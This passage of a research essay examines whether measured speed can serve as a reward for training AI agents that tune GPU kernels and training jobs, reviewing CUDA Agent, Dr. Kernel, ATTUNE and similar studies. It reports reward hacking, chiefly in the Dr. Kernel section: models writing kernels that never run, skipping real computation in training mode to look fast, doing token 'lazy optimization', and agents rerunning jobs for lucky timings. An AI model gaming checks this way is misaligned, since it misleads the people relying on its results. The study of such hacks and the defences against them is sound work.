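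Two of Epoch's findings still apply to systems work. An agent can rerun a job until it gets a good score by chance as easily with timings as with test results. Newer models also had trouble with SDPO, even though the training data for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 likely included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by building on a partial reimplementation of the method, while Fable 5.1 gave up on implementing it after several negative experiments. Neither matched the original result. This failure is more relevant to systems engineering than the failure to invent something, because systems engineering consists largely of getting known ideas to work.

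### Work without a throughput number

Epoch AI has divided AI research and development into more than sixty tasks, and making code faster is a small part of that list. Even an engineer who works only on training systems does a lot of work that cannot be evaluated by measuring speed.

Step time does not measure reliability, for example. Beam's pretraining had to recover from an interruption about every five hours, and 23% of the total time did not contribute to the final model. The kernel change that cut step time by 10% could have saved at most about 8% of the total time, because only 77% of that time went to steps that contributed to the final model. Eliminating the lost time would have saved almost three times as much. Goodput does measure this loss, but only over days or weeks, which makes it a very slow reward.

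Other decisions depend on risks that a short test does not reveal. Suppose a change would cut one day from a 20-day run but could ruin the model in a way nobody notices until the end. If failure wastes the full 20 days, the change is worth making only when the chance of failure is below about 5%. A timing run measures the day saved but does not estimate the chance of failure. The laboratory also sees only one outcome, so it learns little about whether the decision was sound.

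Deciding what to build is even harder to score. A team might spend six months on a new communication library, a better scheduler or support for the next generation of GPUs. It can measure the finished system's throughput only months after the decision, and even then nobody knows how the alternatives would have turned out.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They point out that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use verifiable tasks, where progress has been rapid. Their evidence on open-ended tasks comes from the study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which Kapoor and Narayanan also took part.

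That study gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each. The original authors then graded the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents completed all the engineering without help, and one repaired four rented GPU machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing, but they failed at judgment. One agent ruled out six approaches on weak evidence in the first 14 hours and never changed course in the remaining 110.

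Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were grading. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures. They also say they do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving well-defined scores. The study gives mixed evidence about systems engineering, because what the agents did well is a large part of that job.

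Anthropic gives an example of an agent doing well without a speed score. A routine software upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of the company's training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude examined the running jobs, tested one environment setting at a time and found the obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken two to three days.

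Anthropic chose this incident as an illustration, so it does not show how often Claude succeeds. The company reports a 76% success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but another copy of Claude judged which attempts succeeded. Still, the incident weakens the claim that diagnosis cannot be rewarded automatically. The job crashed with the flag on and ran with it off. When an agent can reproduce a crash, rerunning the job gives a pass-or-fail test, and a laboratory could turn old incidents into training tasks. There is no such test for a fault that appears once a week on one of thousands of GPUs.

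Agents have also taken on some of the choices around a training job. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a loosely specified prompt. Sol had to find suitable configurations, choose the GPUs, launch the training script and check that it ran properly. However, a researcher had already decided that Luna needed post-training, and OpenAI's 81-page system card does not mention Sol's part in it, as Kirgis and colleagues point out.

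### The middle position

Many people on both sides could accept that AI will automate the measurable part of the job early and the rest later. Before current agents existed, AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) already considered engineering easier to automate than generating ideas. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay skeptical of explosive AI progress, describes making existing AI systems faster and more efficient as a verifiable task on which progress has been rapid, and says that companies already use agents for it productively.

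The essay predicts limited consequences because, under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that do not get faster limit the gain from speeding up the others. If tuning takes 40% of a team's time and agents do it 100 times as fast, the other 60% takes as long as before, and the team's whole job speeds up only about 1.7 times. Anthropic expects larger consequences because it thinks most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On that view, agents could automate much more than 40% of the work. Nobody has measured the share well enough to settle the disagreement.

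The middle position fits the evidence better than either extreme, but throughput is the wrong place to draw its line. Crash diagnosis has no throughput number, yet an agent did it quickly in a case where it could test its answer. A better dividing line is whether someone can build a reliable check at an acceptable cost. That leaves several questions about speed rewards on which the two sides expect different answers:

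1. Does training a model on measured speed teach it to write faster GPU code? Single kernels are the easiest case, so failure there would count heavily against the whole idea.
2. Can throughput guide an agent on a job that spans several servers, and can a laboratory afford enough measurements?
3. How do agents raise the measured speed without making training faster, and how much of this can a correctness gate catch?
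4. Does a faster recipe still train the same model, including in ways that a short test would miss?
5. How large must a gain be, and how many repeated timings does it take, before an agent learns from speed and not from noise?
6. Do gains found on a few GPUs hold on thousands? If they do not, the cheap measurements that could make training affordable would teach the agent the wrong lessons.

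## What happened when models were trained to write faster GPU code

In the closest direct tests of a speed reward, several groups trained language models to write single GPU kernels, using the kernels' measured speed as the reward, and then tested the models on other tasks.

Each task starts with a short program in PyTorch, a widely used software library for building AI models. The program performs one operation or a few in a row, such as multiplying two matrices and summing the result. The model must write a kernel that produces the same output faster. An automatic check compiles the kernel, compares its output with the original's on random inputs, and times it.

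### KernelBench and its baselines

Most of these experiments use KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 such tasks. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, and Level 3 has 50 larger pieces of neural networks.

The size of a speedup depends on the baseline. In PyTorch's default "eager" mode, the GPU runs each operation separately and writes every intermediate result to memory. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, merges operations into shared kernels where it can, which avoids much of that memory traffic, so it is usually harder to beat than eager mode.

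Two projects from 2025 used KernelBench for both training and testing. Kevin, a 32-billion-parameter model that revised its kernels over several turns, was trained on one part of the benchmark and tested on another. CUDA-L1 was trained and tested on the same tasks. In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticize both projects for data leakage, because the scores may reflect familiarity with the benchmark more than general skill.

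In an experiment by the company Makora, training a model on tasks from the benchmark used to test it helped about as much as training on ten times as many tasks from other sources. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, held back part of the KernelBench benchmark for testing and trained copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 on different sets of tasks. The untrained model wrote correct kernels for 36% of the held-back tasks. Training on 100 tasks from other sources raised this to 41%, training on 1,000 such tasks raised it to 58%, and training on 100 other KernelBench tasks raised it to 57%.

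### CUDA Agent

CUDA Agent, a system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, produced the largest gain. CUDA is NVIDIA's low-level language for programming its GPUs. Dai and colleagues started with Seed1.6, a mixture-of-experts model with 230 billion parameters, and generated 6,000 training tasks, most of which chain two PyTorch operations. They kept only tasks that ran in 1 to 100 milliseconds, gave repeatable outputs, and did not closely resemble a KernelBench task.

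In each attempt, the agent could take up to 150 turns to edit code, compile it, test it and time it. A pool of 128 NVIDIA H20 GPUs ran the tests and timings separately from the other work, so that jobs would not disturb each other's measurements. The final reward had four levels:

- −1 if the kernel was wrong
- 1 if it was correct but no more than 5% faster than eager mode
- 2 if it was more than 5% faster than eager mode only
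- 3 if it was more than 5% faster than both eager mode and torch.compile

The first training run collapsed after 17 steps. Dai and colleagues blame the rarity of CUDA code, which they put at less than 0.01% of pretraining data. The model therefore gave many tokens in its own kernels very low probabilities, some around one in a billion. The training algorithm scales each update by the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. The software that generated the attempts rounded numbers differently from the software that trained the model, and with such tiny probabilities, a small rounding error could make the ratio enormous.

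To fix this, they added a warm-up. They first used reinforcement learning to train the model to write a kernel in a single reply. They then had this model make full agent attempts, discarded those that failed or kept repeating the same steps, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. They also used the attempts to train a critic, a second network that predicts the final reward from partway through an attempt. Their algorithm uses these predictions to estimate which actions helped.

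After the warm-up, training ran for 150 steps with a batch size of 1,024. If each item in a batch was one attempt, this stage used about 150,000 attempts, well under 1% of the number that Beam's agent needed. The smaller number is encouraging for training-systems engineering, where each attempt would take far more compute.

The table gives results over all 250 KernelBench tasks. The speedup is the geometric mean over correct kernels, so a value below 1 means these kernels were typically slower than torch.compile.

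| Model | Correct | Faster than torch.compile | Speedup over torch.compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.6, before training | 74.0% | 27.2% | 0.69x |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.2% | 66.4% | 1.46x |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.2% | 69.6% | 1.42x |
| CUDA Agent | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.11x |

CUDA Agent beat torch.compile on 97% of Level 1 tasks, 100% of Level 2 tasks and 90% of Level 3 tasks. The untrained model beat torch.compile on 2% of Level 3 tasks.

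Unlike Anthropic's training-speed test, this experiment comes close to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning, because it compares the same model before and after training, with the same tools, on tasks left out of the training set. The comparison with Claude and Gemini is less informative today because both models date from November 2025.

Feedback during the attempt made a large difference. A version trained only to write kernels in a single reply, without seeing compiler errors or timings, beat torch.compile on 14.1% of tasks, which is worse than the untrained model. Versions trained without the fine-tuning or the critic's warm-up reached about 50% before their training collapsed.

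The headline figure should be discounted somewhat. For each task, Dai and colleagues scored the fastest correct kernel from anywhere in an attempt of up to 200 turns, and picking the best of many noisy timings favors kernels that ran fast by chance. The other models had the same advantage, but a model that times more versions has more chances to get a fast timing by luck. Dai and colleagues also did not test against more sophisticated compilers such as TVM, which could be harder to beat.

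Some of the largest speedups came from removing wasted work in the original programs. One Level 1 task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, by another matrix. The original code builds the 4,096 by 4,096 diagonal matrix and runs a full matrix multiplication. CUDA Agent's kernel instead multiplies each row of the other matrix by a single number, and is 73 times as fast as the compiled original. In a Level 2 task, the original multiplies by a large weight matrix and then sums the outputs. Summing the weights first gives the same answer, and the resulting kernel is 24 times as fast.

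A well-tuned training job, such as the Llama job with its ceiling of 2.7x, offers few such opportunities. The mean speedup of 1.52x on Level 3 is probably a better guide to what the agent could do with realistic code.

Some of the gains would not carry over to training. CUDA Agent made one block of an image-recognition network 3.59 times as fast, partly by switching to a less precise number format and partly by folding a normalization step into the preceding operation's weights. The folding works only on a finished model, because during training this kind of normalization depends on the current batch.

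### Dr. Kernel and "lazy optimization"

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, looked more closely at how a speed reward can go wrong. They trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to write kernels in Triton, a language based on Python that is easier to use than CUDA. The models first learned from 8,000 examples in which GPT-5 wrote and revised kernels. Reinforcement learning followed, with three turns per attempt and a reward after each turn:

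$$R = C + C \cdot \min\left(\frac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}},\ 3\right)$$

*C* is 1 for a correct kernel and 0 otherwise, and the two times are the running times of the eager PyTorch code and the model's version. The cap at 3 limits the effect of faulty timings. Each turn also received credit for later turns' rewards, so a slow first draft could still score well if it led to a fast kernel. Without this credit, first drafts became much worse.

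Under this formula, a copy of the original PyTorch code would earn a reward of 2, half the maximum. An earlier model, AutoTriton, was trained with a rule that rewarded only code that contained a Triton kernel, but a model can satisfy that rule by writing a kernel and never calling it. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the code also skipped the real computation when the network was in training mode, which made it look very fast.

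The hacking check records which Triton kernels the GPU actually launches. It runs the code in both training and evaluation mode, and marks the answer incorrect if no Triton kernel runs in either. Without the check, the 8-billion-parameter model stopped improving after about 50 training steps. With it, the share of hacked answers from the 14-billion-parameter model on Level 2 fell from about 20% to about 3%. These figures count only hacks that the check can detect.

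The check does not catch a kernel that runs but does almost nothing useful. In one example, the model wrote a kernel for a simple summation and left every other operation to PyTorch. The kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU's running time. Liu and colleagues call this lazy optimization. The resulting code is correct and may be slightly faster than the original, so this is not cheating in the usual sense, but it leaves the parts of the program that take the most time unchanged.

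The formula does little to discourage this. A 2% gain earns 2.02, while a 20% gain, which is much harder to get, earns only 2.20. During training, the share of Level 2 kernels that at least matched the original's speed kept rising, but the share that were at least 1.2 times as fast stopped rising after about 100 steps.

Liu and colleagues first suspected that training was unstable. They discarded attempts to which the generating and training software assigned different probabilities, the same kind of mismatch that Dai and colleagues blamed for their training collapse. Training became smoother, but the share of kernels reaching a 1.2x speedup was no higher.

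They then changed the reward. A profiler measured how much of the total GPU time the program spent in the model's own kernels, and they added this fraction to the reward for correct answers:

$$P = \frac{T_{\text{generated}}}{T_{\text{total}}}$$

They also removed lazy attempts from the training data. They dropped every attempt with *P* below 0.3, kept all those above 0.4, and kept some in between. Together, the two changes substantially raised the share of kernels reaching 1.2x. In one example, the improved model's kernels accounted for 86.15% of the GPU time.

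The new term seems to invite a different trick, because a slower kernel takes up a larger share of the time. Let *a* be the time spent in PyTorch code that the model left alone and *g* the time spent in its own kernels, both as fractions of the original running time. Below the cap, the speedup and the profiling term add up to

$$\frac{1}{a+g} + \frac{g}{a+g} = \frac{1+g}{a+g}$$

Below the cap, slowing the kernel down (raising *g*) lowers the total reward as long as *a* is less than 1. Above the cap, it raises the reward. With *a* = 0.1, for example, raising *g* from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the speedup from 5x to 3.3x but increases the total reward from 4.50 to 4.67. This hardly matters for Dr. Kernel, because such models rarely achieve speedups above 3x, but it would matter for a stronger agent.

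On Level 2, reinforcement learning raised the share of the smaller model's kernels that were correct and at least 1.2 times as fast as eager PyTorch from 5.6% after supervised training to 20.0%. The larger model reached 25.6%, close to Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 26.7% and GPT-5 at 28.6%. With more turns, it reached 31.6%, and scoring its best kernel from all turns instead of its last one raised this to 47.8%. CUDA Agent's results used the same kind of scoring, so this increase gives a rough idea of how much the scoring may have raised them.

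The gains nearly vanished when the kernels were compared with code compiled by torch.compile. Only 1.9% of the larger model's Level 2 kernels were at least 1.2 times as fast as the compiled code, and 23.5% were at least as fast. The compiler already did much of what the model had learned to do.

CUDA Agent, by contrast, beat torch.compile on every Level 2 task. It used a model 16 times as large, allowed up to 200 turns instead of three, and counted only the best kernel. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these mattered most.

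### Correctness improved more than speed

In other experiments, training mostly taught models to write kernels that work. After Tehrani and colleagues trained GPT-5 on 1,000 tasks, it wrote a correct kernel on the first try for 77.0% of KernelBench tasks, up from 43.7%. It beat torch.compile on only 21.8% of tasks, up from 14.8%. The proportion of correct kernels that beat torch.compile fell from about 34% to 28%, perhaps because the newly solved tasks were harder.

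Tehrani and colleagues attribute part of this to their reward, which passes the speedup through an S-shaped curve with a maximum of 1. A correct kernel gets 0.55 for matching torch.compile's speed and 0.77 for running twice as fast. The company's search agent, MakoraGenerate, uses the trained model to produce and refine many candidates. It beat torch.compile on 72.9% of tasks, a result that reflects both training and search.

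The chipmaker AMD found a similar pattern. In *AMDKernelVault*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a large collection of kernels for AMD's GPUs, then applied reinforcement learning. On a test of speeding up existing kernels, reinforcement learning raised the share of correct answers from 70% to 84%. The average speedup of the ten best correct kernels rose only from 1.06x to 1.14x, while GPT-5 reached 1.32x. The speedup rose more on a separate benchmark of Triton kernels, from 1.19x to 1.46x.

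The AMD experiments also show why a model needs some skill before reinforcement learning starts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *G* pass-or-fail attempts all score the same, and so teach nothing, is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

At a 6% success rate and eight attempts per group, about 61% of groups contain no successful attempt and so provide no learning signal. AMD's reward therefore gives partial credit to code that compiles but produces wrong output. Supervised training beforehand helped even more. On the Triton benchmark, the fully trained model solved 33.2% of tasks, compared with 8.5% for a version without the supervised stage.

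In *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026), Zhou, Liu and colleagues at Huawei trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write kernels for the company's Ascend chips. After training, the model wrote 73 correct Level 1 kernels out of 100, up from 20, and 23 were faster than eager PyTorch, up from 8. On Level 3, it wrote 10 correct kernels out of 50, none faster than eager PyTorch.

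These results come from a stricter test. Zhou and colleagues argue that the usual tolerance of 0.01, which CUDA Agent also used, lets some incorrect kernels through, so they cut the relative tolerance to about 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers.

It is unclear how much of Huawei's gain on KernelBench came from changing the model's weights. In a separate multi-turn comparison on Ascend chips, the untrained model had the same kind of checks, profiling and reference material, and it wrote 71 correct Level 1 kernels, 32 of them faster than eager PyTorch. The evidence that training helped is stronger on a second benchmark of Ascend kernels, where the trained model solved 9 of the 11 hardest tasks and the untrained model with the same tools solved 4.

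Skill at writing code for one kind of chip may not carry over to another. Zhou and colleagues tested the 14-billion-parameter Dr. Kernel model on Ascend hardware, where it wrote a correct kernel for only 1 of 100 Level 2 tasks. On NVIDIA GPUs, about half of its Level 2 kernels were correct and at least as fast as eager PyTorch. The stricter tolerance in the Ascend test may explain some of the drop but is unlikely to explain all of it.

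### How the reward formula changes the lesson

A model can learn different things from the same speedup measurements, depending on the reward formula. Suppose four correct kernels for one task have measured speedups of 1.02x, 1.2x, 2x and 100x, and the 100x figure is false because of a timing fault. The table shows the reward each kernel would get under four formulas. The number in brackets is the advantage, which is the reward minus the average of the four kernels' rewards.

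| Reward formula | 1.02x | 1.2x | 2x | False 100x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ratio | 1.02 (−25.0) | 1.20 (−24.9) | 2.00 (−24.1) | 100 (+73.9) |
| Ratio capped at 3 | 2.02 (−0.79) | 2.20 (−0.61) | 3.00 (+0.20) | 4.00 (+1.20) |
| Milestones | 1 (−1.5) | 3 (+0.5) | 3 (+0.5) | 3 (+0.5) |
| Capped squared logarithm | 1.40 (−0.48) | 1.43 (−0.45) | 1.78 (−0.10) | 2.90 (+1.02) |

The capped ratio is Dr. Kernel's reward before the profiling term, including the 1 for correctness. The milestones are CUDA Agent's, on the assumption that eager mode and torch.compile take equally long. If eager mode were slower, the 1.02x kernel could earn 2. The last row is AMD's formula, which pays 0.4 for compiling, 1.0 for correctness and, for a speedup *s* of at least 1,

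$$\min\left(0.375\,(\log_2 s)^2,\ 1.5\right)$$

With the raw ratio, one bad timing distorts the advantages of the whole group. Among the three genuine attempts alone, the 2x kernel would have had an advantage of +0.59, but the false result lowers it to −24.1. AMD's formula reduces this effect but still leaves the 2x kernel slightly below average. It also gives almost no reward for small gains, which discourages lazy optimization but would be a drawback in training-systems engineering, where a 5% gain can be worth a lot of money. The capped ratio and the milestones both keep the 2x kernel above average.

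Dai and colleagues compared the first and third formulas. They trained a version of CUDA Agent on the raw speedup over torch.compile, with a reward of −1 for incorrect kernels. Its kernels were correct 96.8% of the time, compared with 98.8% for the version trained on milestones, but they beat torch.compile on only 60.4% of tasks, compared with 96.8% for the milestone version.

This result counts against the argument that speed makes a good reward because it is continuous. A score with only four values worked much better than the raw speedup ratio. The score's milestones may have helped because they resemble the test, as both depend on beating torch.compile. But the score also produced a higher mean speedup, 2.11x against 1.25x, even though the raw ratio rewards large speedups more directly.

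Dai and colleagues think that the raw ratio suffered from outliers and from a bias toward easy tasks. The diagonal-matrix task starts from a wasteful program and allows a speedup of 73x, while a carefully written program may allow only 1.1x. If both contribute to the same update, the wasteful program dominates it. Training jobs also vary in how much speedup they allow, because some start from poor recipes and others from well-tuned ones.

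Milestones give the same reward for a 1.2x speedup as for a 2x speedup, so the agent has no reason to continue after passing the last threshold. They also give the full reward for any false speedup above about 5%, which makes even small measurement errors worth exploiting. Ordinary noise could be enough to push a mediocre kernel past the threshold. Like the other three formulas, milestones still require correct measurements.

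### From single kernels to training jobs

Speed rewards worked for GPU kernels, which were the easiest case. CUDA Agent shows that training on measured speed can turn a model that usually fails to beat a compiler into one that nearly always beats it. This supports using speed rewards to train agents that engineer training systems, since writing kernels is part of that job and the agent learned to profile code, find bottlenecks and fix them.

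However, these tasks leave out much of what makes a training job hard to tune. They time only the forward pass, but a training kernel also needs a version for the backward pass, where most of the arithmetic takes place. Each task runs on a single GPU, so the agent never has to divide a model between GPUs, overlap communication with computation or decide which activations to keep in memory.

A kernel that runs faster when tested alone can slow down the job that uses it. Beam's normalization kernel, for example, delayed communication, which a test of the kernel alone would not have shown.

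The tasks also take unusually little GPU time to measure. Dai and colleagues excluded programs that took longer than 100 milliseconds in eager mode, and Tehrani and colleagues excluded those that took longer than a second, because slow tasks would have held up training. One 20-second step of the Llama job on 64 GPUs used more than 10,000 times as much GPU time as one run of the slowest program in CUDA Agent's training set.

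## Whether throughput can guide agents on multi-node jobs, and what each measurement costs

An agent that tunes a whole training job gets far fewer measurements than an agent that writes kernels. ATTUNE, Amazon's tuning agent, often finds a much faster recipe within about a dozen test runs. But ATTUNE only searches, so its success does not show that a model could learn to tune jobs from throughput, and the cost of each measurement makes that expensive to test.

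### How ATTUNE searches

An engineer gives ATTUNE a working recipe, a cluster and a budget in GPU-hours, and the agent then works unattended. Fan and colleagues describe a cycle that repeats after every test run:

1. The agent reads the run's step time, how much the step time varied, and how much memory each pipeline stage used. If it still cannot tell what is slow, it profiles a run, and a script divides each stage's step into computation, communication, work on the host computer and idle time.
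2. It writes down what it thinks limits the speed, which change should help, and by how much.
3. It reads the framework's source code to check what the setting really does. It then changes that setting alone, or one group of parallelism settings that depend on each other.
4. A separate program copies the baseline job, applies the change and launches 14 training steps.
5. That program computes throughput per GPU over the last ten steps and charges the run to the budget. The new recipe replaces the best one so far only if it is faster by more than the noise band, usually 3%.

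A correctness gate outside the agent rejects changes known to alter what the model learns. A campaign (all the runs on one job) ends when the budget runs out or the agent judges that nothing else is worth trying.

One campaign on GLM-4.5, with 128 GPUs, shows how much depends on interpreting the scores. The public recipe used tensor parallelism across pairs of GPUs and placed the experts so that tokens traveled between servers. The agent first moved each group of experts inside one server. Throughput barely changed, so the agent concluded that expert placement did not matter. It then removed tensor parallelism to reduce communication, but the job ran out of memory with 8 pipeline stages and again with 16.

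The agent next added full recomputation, expecting to lose little speed because the GPUs were already idle between kernels. The job fit in memory and ran 47% faster than the public recipe. When the agent went back to 8 stages and the old expert placement, this faster job slowed by about 38%. Expert placement did affect speed, but the slow baseline had hidden this. The final recipe was 54.7% faster than the public one.

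A search that tests one change at a time and keeps only improvements would have missed this recipe, because removing tensor parallelism on its own crashed the job. ATTUNE instructs the agent to retry a layout with memory-saving settings before ruling it out, but the agent did not retry this layout in the other two campaigns on GLM-4.5, which gained only 22% and 25%.

### How much faster the jobs became

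Fan and colleagues ran three campaigns on each of four models that they had not used to develop ATTUNE. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, and each campaign's budget was 30 times the cost of one baseline run. The table gives averages, with throughput in tokens per second per GPU.

| Job | GPUs | Public recipe | ATTUNE's recipe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | 64 B200 | 895 | 2,365 | 164% |
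| GLM-4.5 | 128 B200 | 724 | 969 | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 128 B200 | 395 | 422 | 7% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 128 H100 | 1,072 | 1,072 | 0% |

The largest gains came on jobs whose public recipes were written for different setups. The MiniMax-M2 recipe was for reinforcement learning on 128 GPUs and kept the optimizer's state in CPU memory. Turning off this offloading accounted for about a third of ATTUNE's gain. The GLM-4.5 recipe was for H100s, which have less than half the memory of the B200s used in the test.

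The gains were small for Llama-3.1-405B and Mixtral-8x22B, whose public recipes were benchmarks that vendors had already tuned for the same GPUs. But on Amazon's software these jobs ran at only 58–60% of the throughput the vendors had published, so the hardware could have run them faster. Part of the loss came from other work the training framework did between steps. ATTUNE changes settings but not framework code or kernels, so much of the loss was probably out of its reach. An agent that could also write code would have had more ways to reduce it.

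ATTUNE also sped up four of NVIDIA's benchmark recipes by 7–26%. The Llama-3.1-70B job gained the most, and its MFU rose from 36.4% to 46.0%. The agent stopped splitting sequences across GPUs and switched to a faster attention kernel.

In Amazon's own production jobs, ATTUNE's recipes were on average 1.7 times as fast per GPU as those of the company's experts. The experts' recipes are a stronger baseline than a public recipe written for other hardware. But Amazon developed ATTUNE on the models these jobs train, so some of the gain may come from lessons the agent already had.

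### Comparison with other tuners

Fan and colleagues gave four other tuners the same starting recipes, budgets and correctness gate, again with three campaigns per model. One, OptiCo, is a team of four language-model agents that can change 11 settings. The others, random search and two versions of Bayesian optimization, chose from a larger fixed list. One Bayesian version skipped recipes that a formula predicted would run out of memory.

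| Tuner | MiniMax-M2 gain | GPU-hours used | GLM-4.5 gain | GPU-hours used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATTUNE | 164% | 203 | 34% | 669 |
| OptiCo | 22% | 386 | 0% | 1,407 |
| Bayesian optimization | 47% | 492 | 2% | 1,675 |
| Bayesian optimization with memory filter | 56% | 489 | 4% | 1,695 |
| Random search | 33% | 487 | 8% | 1,688 |

Bayesian optimization and random search give every failed run a score of zero, whatever went wrong. On MiniMax-M2, 53% of launches failed under plain Bayesian optimization and 67% under random search, compared with 23% under ATTUNE. But avoiding crashes was not ATTUNE's main advantage, since the memory filter cut failures to 4% yet raised the average gain only from 47% to 56%.

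The comparison is small, and ATTUNE's developers ran all the tuners themselves. The tuners ran three campaigns each, so chance also matters. One random-search campaign on GLM-4.5 found a recipe 23% faster than the public one, about as good as the recipes from two of ATTUNE's three campaigns.

Fan and colleagues removed one part of ATTUNE at a time to find out what its advantage depends on, running five campaigns per version. They used two smaller models, each on a single eight-GPU server.

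| Version | Gain on GLM-4.7-Flash | Gain on Nemotron-3-Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full ATTUNE | 88.0% | 49.4% |
| Without the written instructions and catalog of past lessons | 66.9% | 42.9% |
| Only OptiCo's 11 settings | 18.1% | 48.6% |
| Without logs and profiles | 73.4% | 47.5% |

OptiCo's list of settings leaves out CPU offload, which gave the largest gain on GLM-4.7-Flash. On Nemotron-3-Nano, the best changes were all on the list, and restricting the agent made no clear difference. OptiCo's poor results may therefore be due more to its list than to its reasoning.

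The version without logs and profiles is the most direct test of throughput as a guide. From each run, the agent saw only the score and whether the run had finished, yet it still achieved most of the gain. The difference from full ATTUNE was not statistically significant on either model. However, the agent could still read the framework's code and the catalog of past lessons, so the score was not its only source of information. Without the logs, results on GLM-4.7-Flash also varied much more between campaigns.

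### Which throughput to maximize

ATTUNE maximizes throughput per GPU. In a production recipe for Qwen3.5-397B, a mixture-of-experts model, it turned off CPU offload, added virtual pipeline stages and halved the number of GPUs. Throughput per GPU rose to 3.9 times the original, but total throughput only about doubled because the new recipe used half as many GPUs.

If another recipe kept all the GPUs and made the job 2.5 times as fast, ATTUNE's recipe would score higher per GPU (3.9 against 2.5) but lower on total throughput (about 1.95 against 2.5). A laboratory with more jobs than GPUs should prefer ATTUNE's recipe, because it frees half the GPUs for other work, but one with a single urgent job and no other use for the GPUs should prefer the faster recipe.

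CCL-Search, the tuner from Ding and colleagues, can combine speed and the number of GPUs in one score:

$$\text{score} = w\,\frac{T_0}{T} + (1-w)\,\frac{N_0}{N}$$

Here *T* is the step time, *N* the number of GPUs, and *T*₀ and *N*₀ their values in the baseline. With *w* = 0.5, the baseline scores 1. Suppose a job takes exactly twice as long on half the GPUs. It uses the same number of GPU-hours and finishes later, but its score rises to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.25. If it took eight times as long on an eighth of the GPUs, it would score about 4.1. An agent trained on this score could learn to shrink every job until it barely fits in memory. Multiplying the two ratios avoids this problem, and for a fixed batch the product is throughput per GPU relative to the baseline.

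### Other agents that tune whole jobs

CCL-Search tuned five settings of a Llama-3.1-8B job on 16 GPUs, using step time as its only score and 15 test runs for each of two training frameworks. The best step time was 1.50 seconds on TorchTitan and 0.44 seconds on Megatron-LM. With TorchTitan's best settings, a step on Megatron-LM took 1.3 seconds, three times as long as with Megatron-LM's own best settings. An agent that memorized good settings on one framework would do badly on another, so reinforcement learning would have to teach it how to investigate a job.

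*ASAP* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from a different group at Google, describes a system that works without repeated test runs. Language-model agents study the profile of a single run on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and propose three ways to divide the work for an engineer to consider. In all three test cases, the recommended layout matched the one that human experts had chosen. One layout cut computing time by 28%, and another raised throughput by a factor of 1.43. In the third case, throughput rose by a factor of 2.58, but the engineers had also increased the batch size, which changes how the model trains.

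ASAP's results suggest that a good profile can replace many measurements when the bottleneck is clear. But the evidence is thin, because there were only three cases and the agents' database already contained one of the solutions. ASAP lists reinforcement learning as future work.

### What training could add to a search

If all of ATTUNE's GLM-4.5 campaigns had matched the best one, the average recipe would have been about 15% faster. Training could make the agent more consistent by rewarding attempts in which it retried a promising layout after a crash.

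Training could also correct a model's mistaken predictions. Fan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 about the 106 entries in their curated catalog without showing it the catalog. For 27 entries, the model's answers contradicted what the campaigns had measured. For example, it predicted that fusing operations and overlapping communication would add up to a large gain, but in the campaigns these settings made no difference or slowed the job down. A model whose predictions failed in this way across thousands of training attempts might stop making them.

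But both problems have remedies that take less compute. A laboratory could run three GLM-4.5 campaigns and keep the fastest recipe. This would take about 2,000 GPU-hours, and the fastest recipe would save that much in less than two days of training on 128 GPUs. The developers also plan to enforce the most important search rules in code. Mistaken expectations can go into the catalog. Together with the rest of the written instructions, the catalog raised the gain on GLM-4.7-Flash from 67% to 88%.

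The agent writes the catalog itself and can get things wrong. Of 155 lessons from ATTUNE's development, 31 were wrong and another 11 had no support in the records. A wrong entry about tensor parallelism kept one GLM-4.5 campaign from reaching the best layout. Reinforcement learning depends less on the agent's explanations, since a false belief that leads to slow recipes also leads to low rewards. However, a person can correct the catalog more easily.

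The best evidence that training can beat search comes from a related task, solving problems from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 12 of these problems, with the quality of its predictions as the reward. After training, it produced better solutions than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model working inside a search program, on 8 of the 12 problems. The average improvement over Claude was 22%.

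This result supports spending some of the computing budget on changing the model's weights. But the small model was trained and tested on the same problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024. A training-systems agent would have to do well on jobs it had never seen and compete with a current model that has a good catalog.

### Reinforcement learning on whole jobs so far

Researchers were using a program's speed to train systems that arrange its work before language-model agents existed. In 2017, a group at Google used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to assign the parts of a model to processors, with a reward based on the measured running time.

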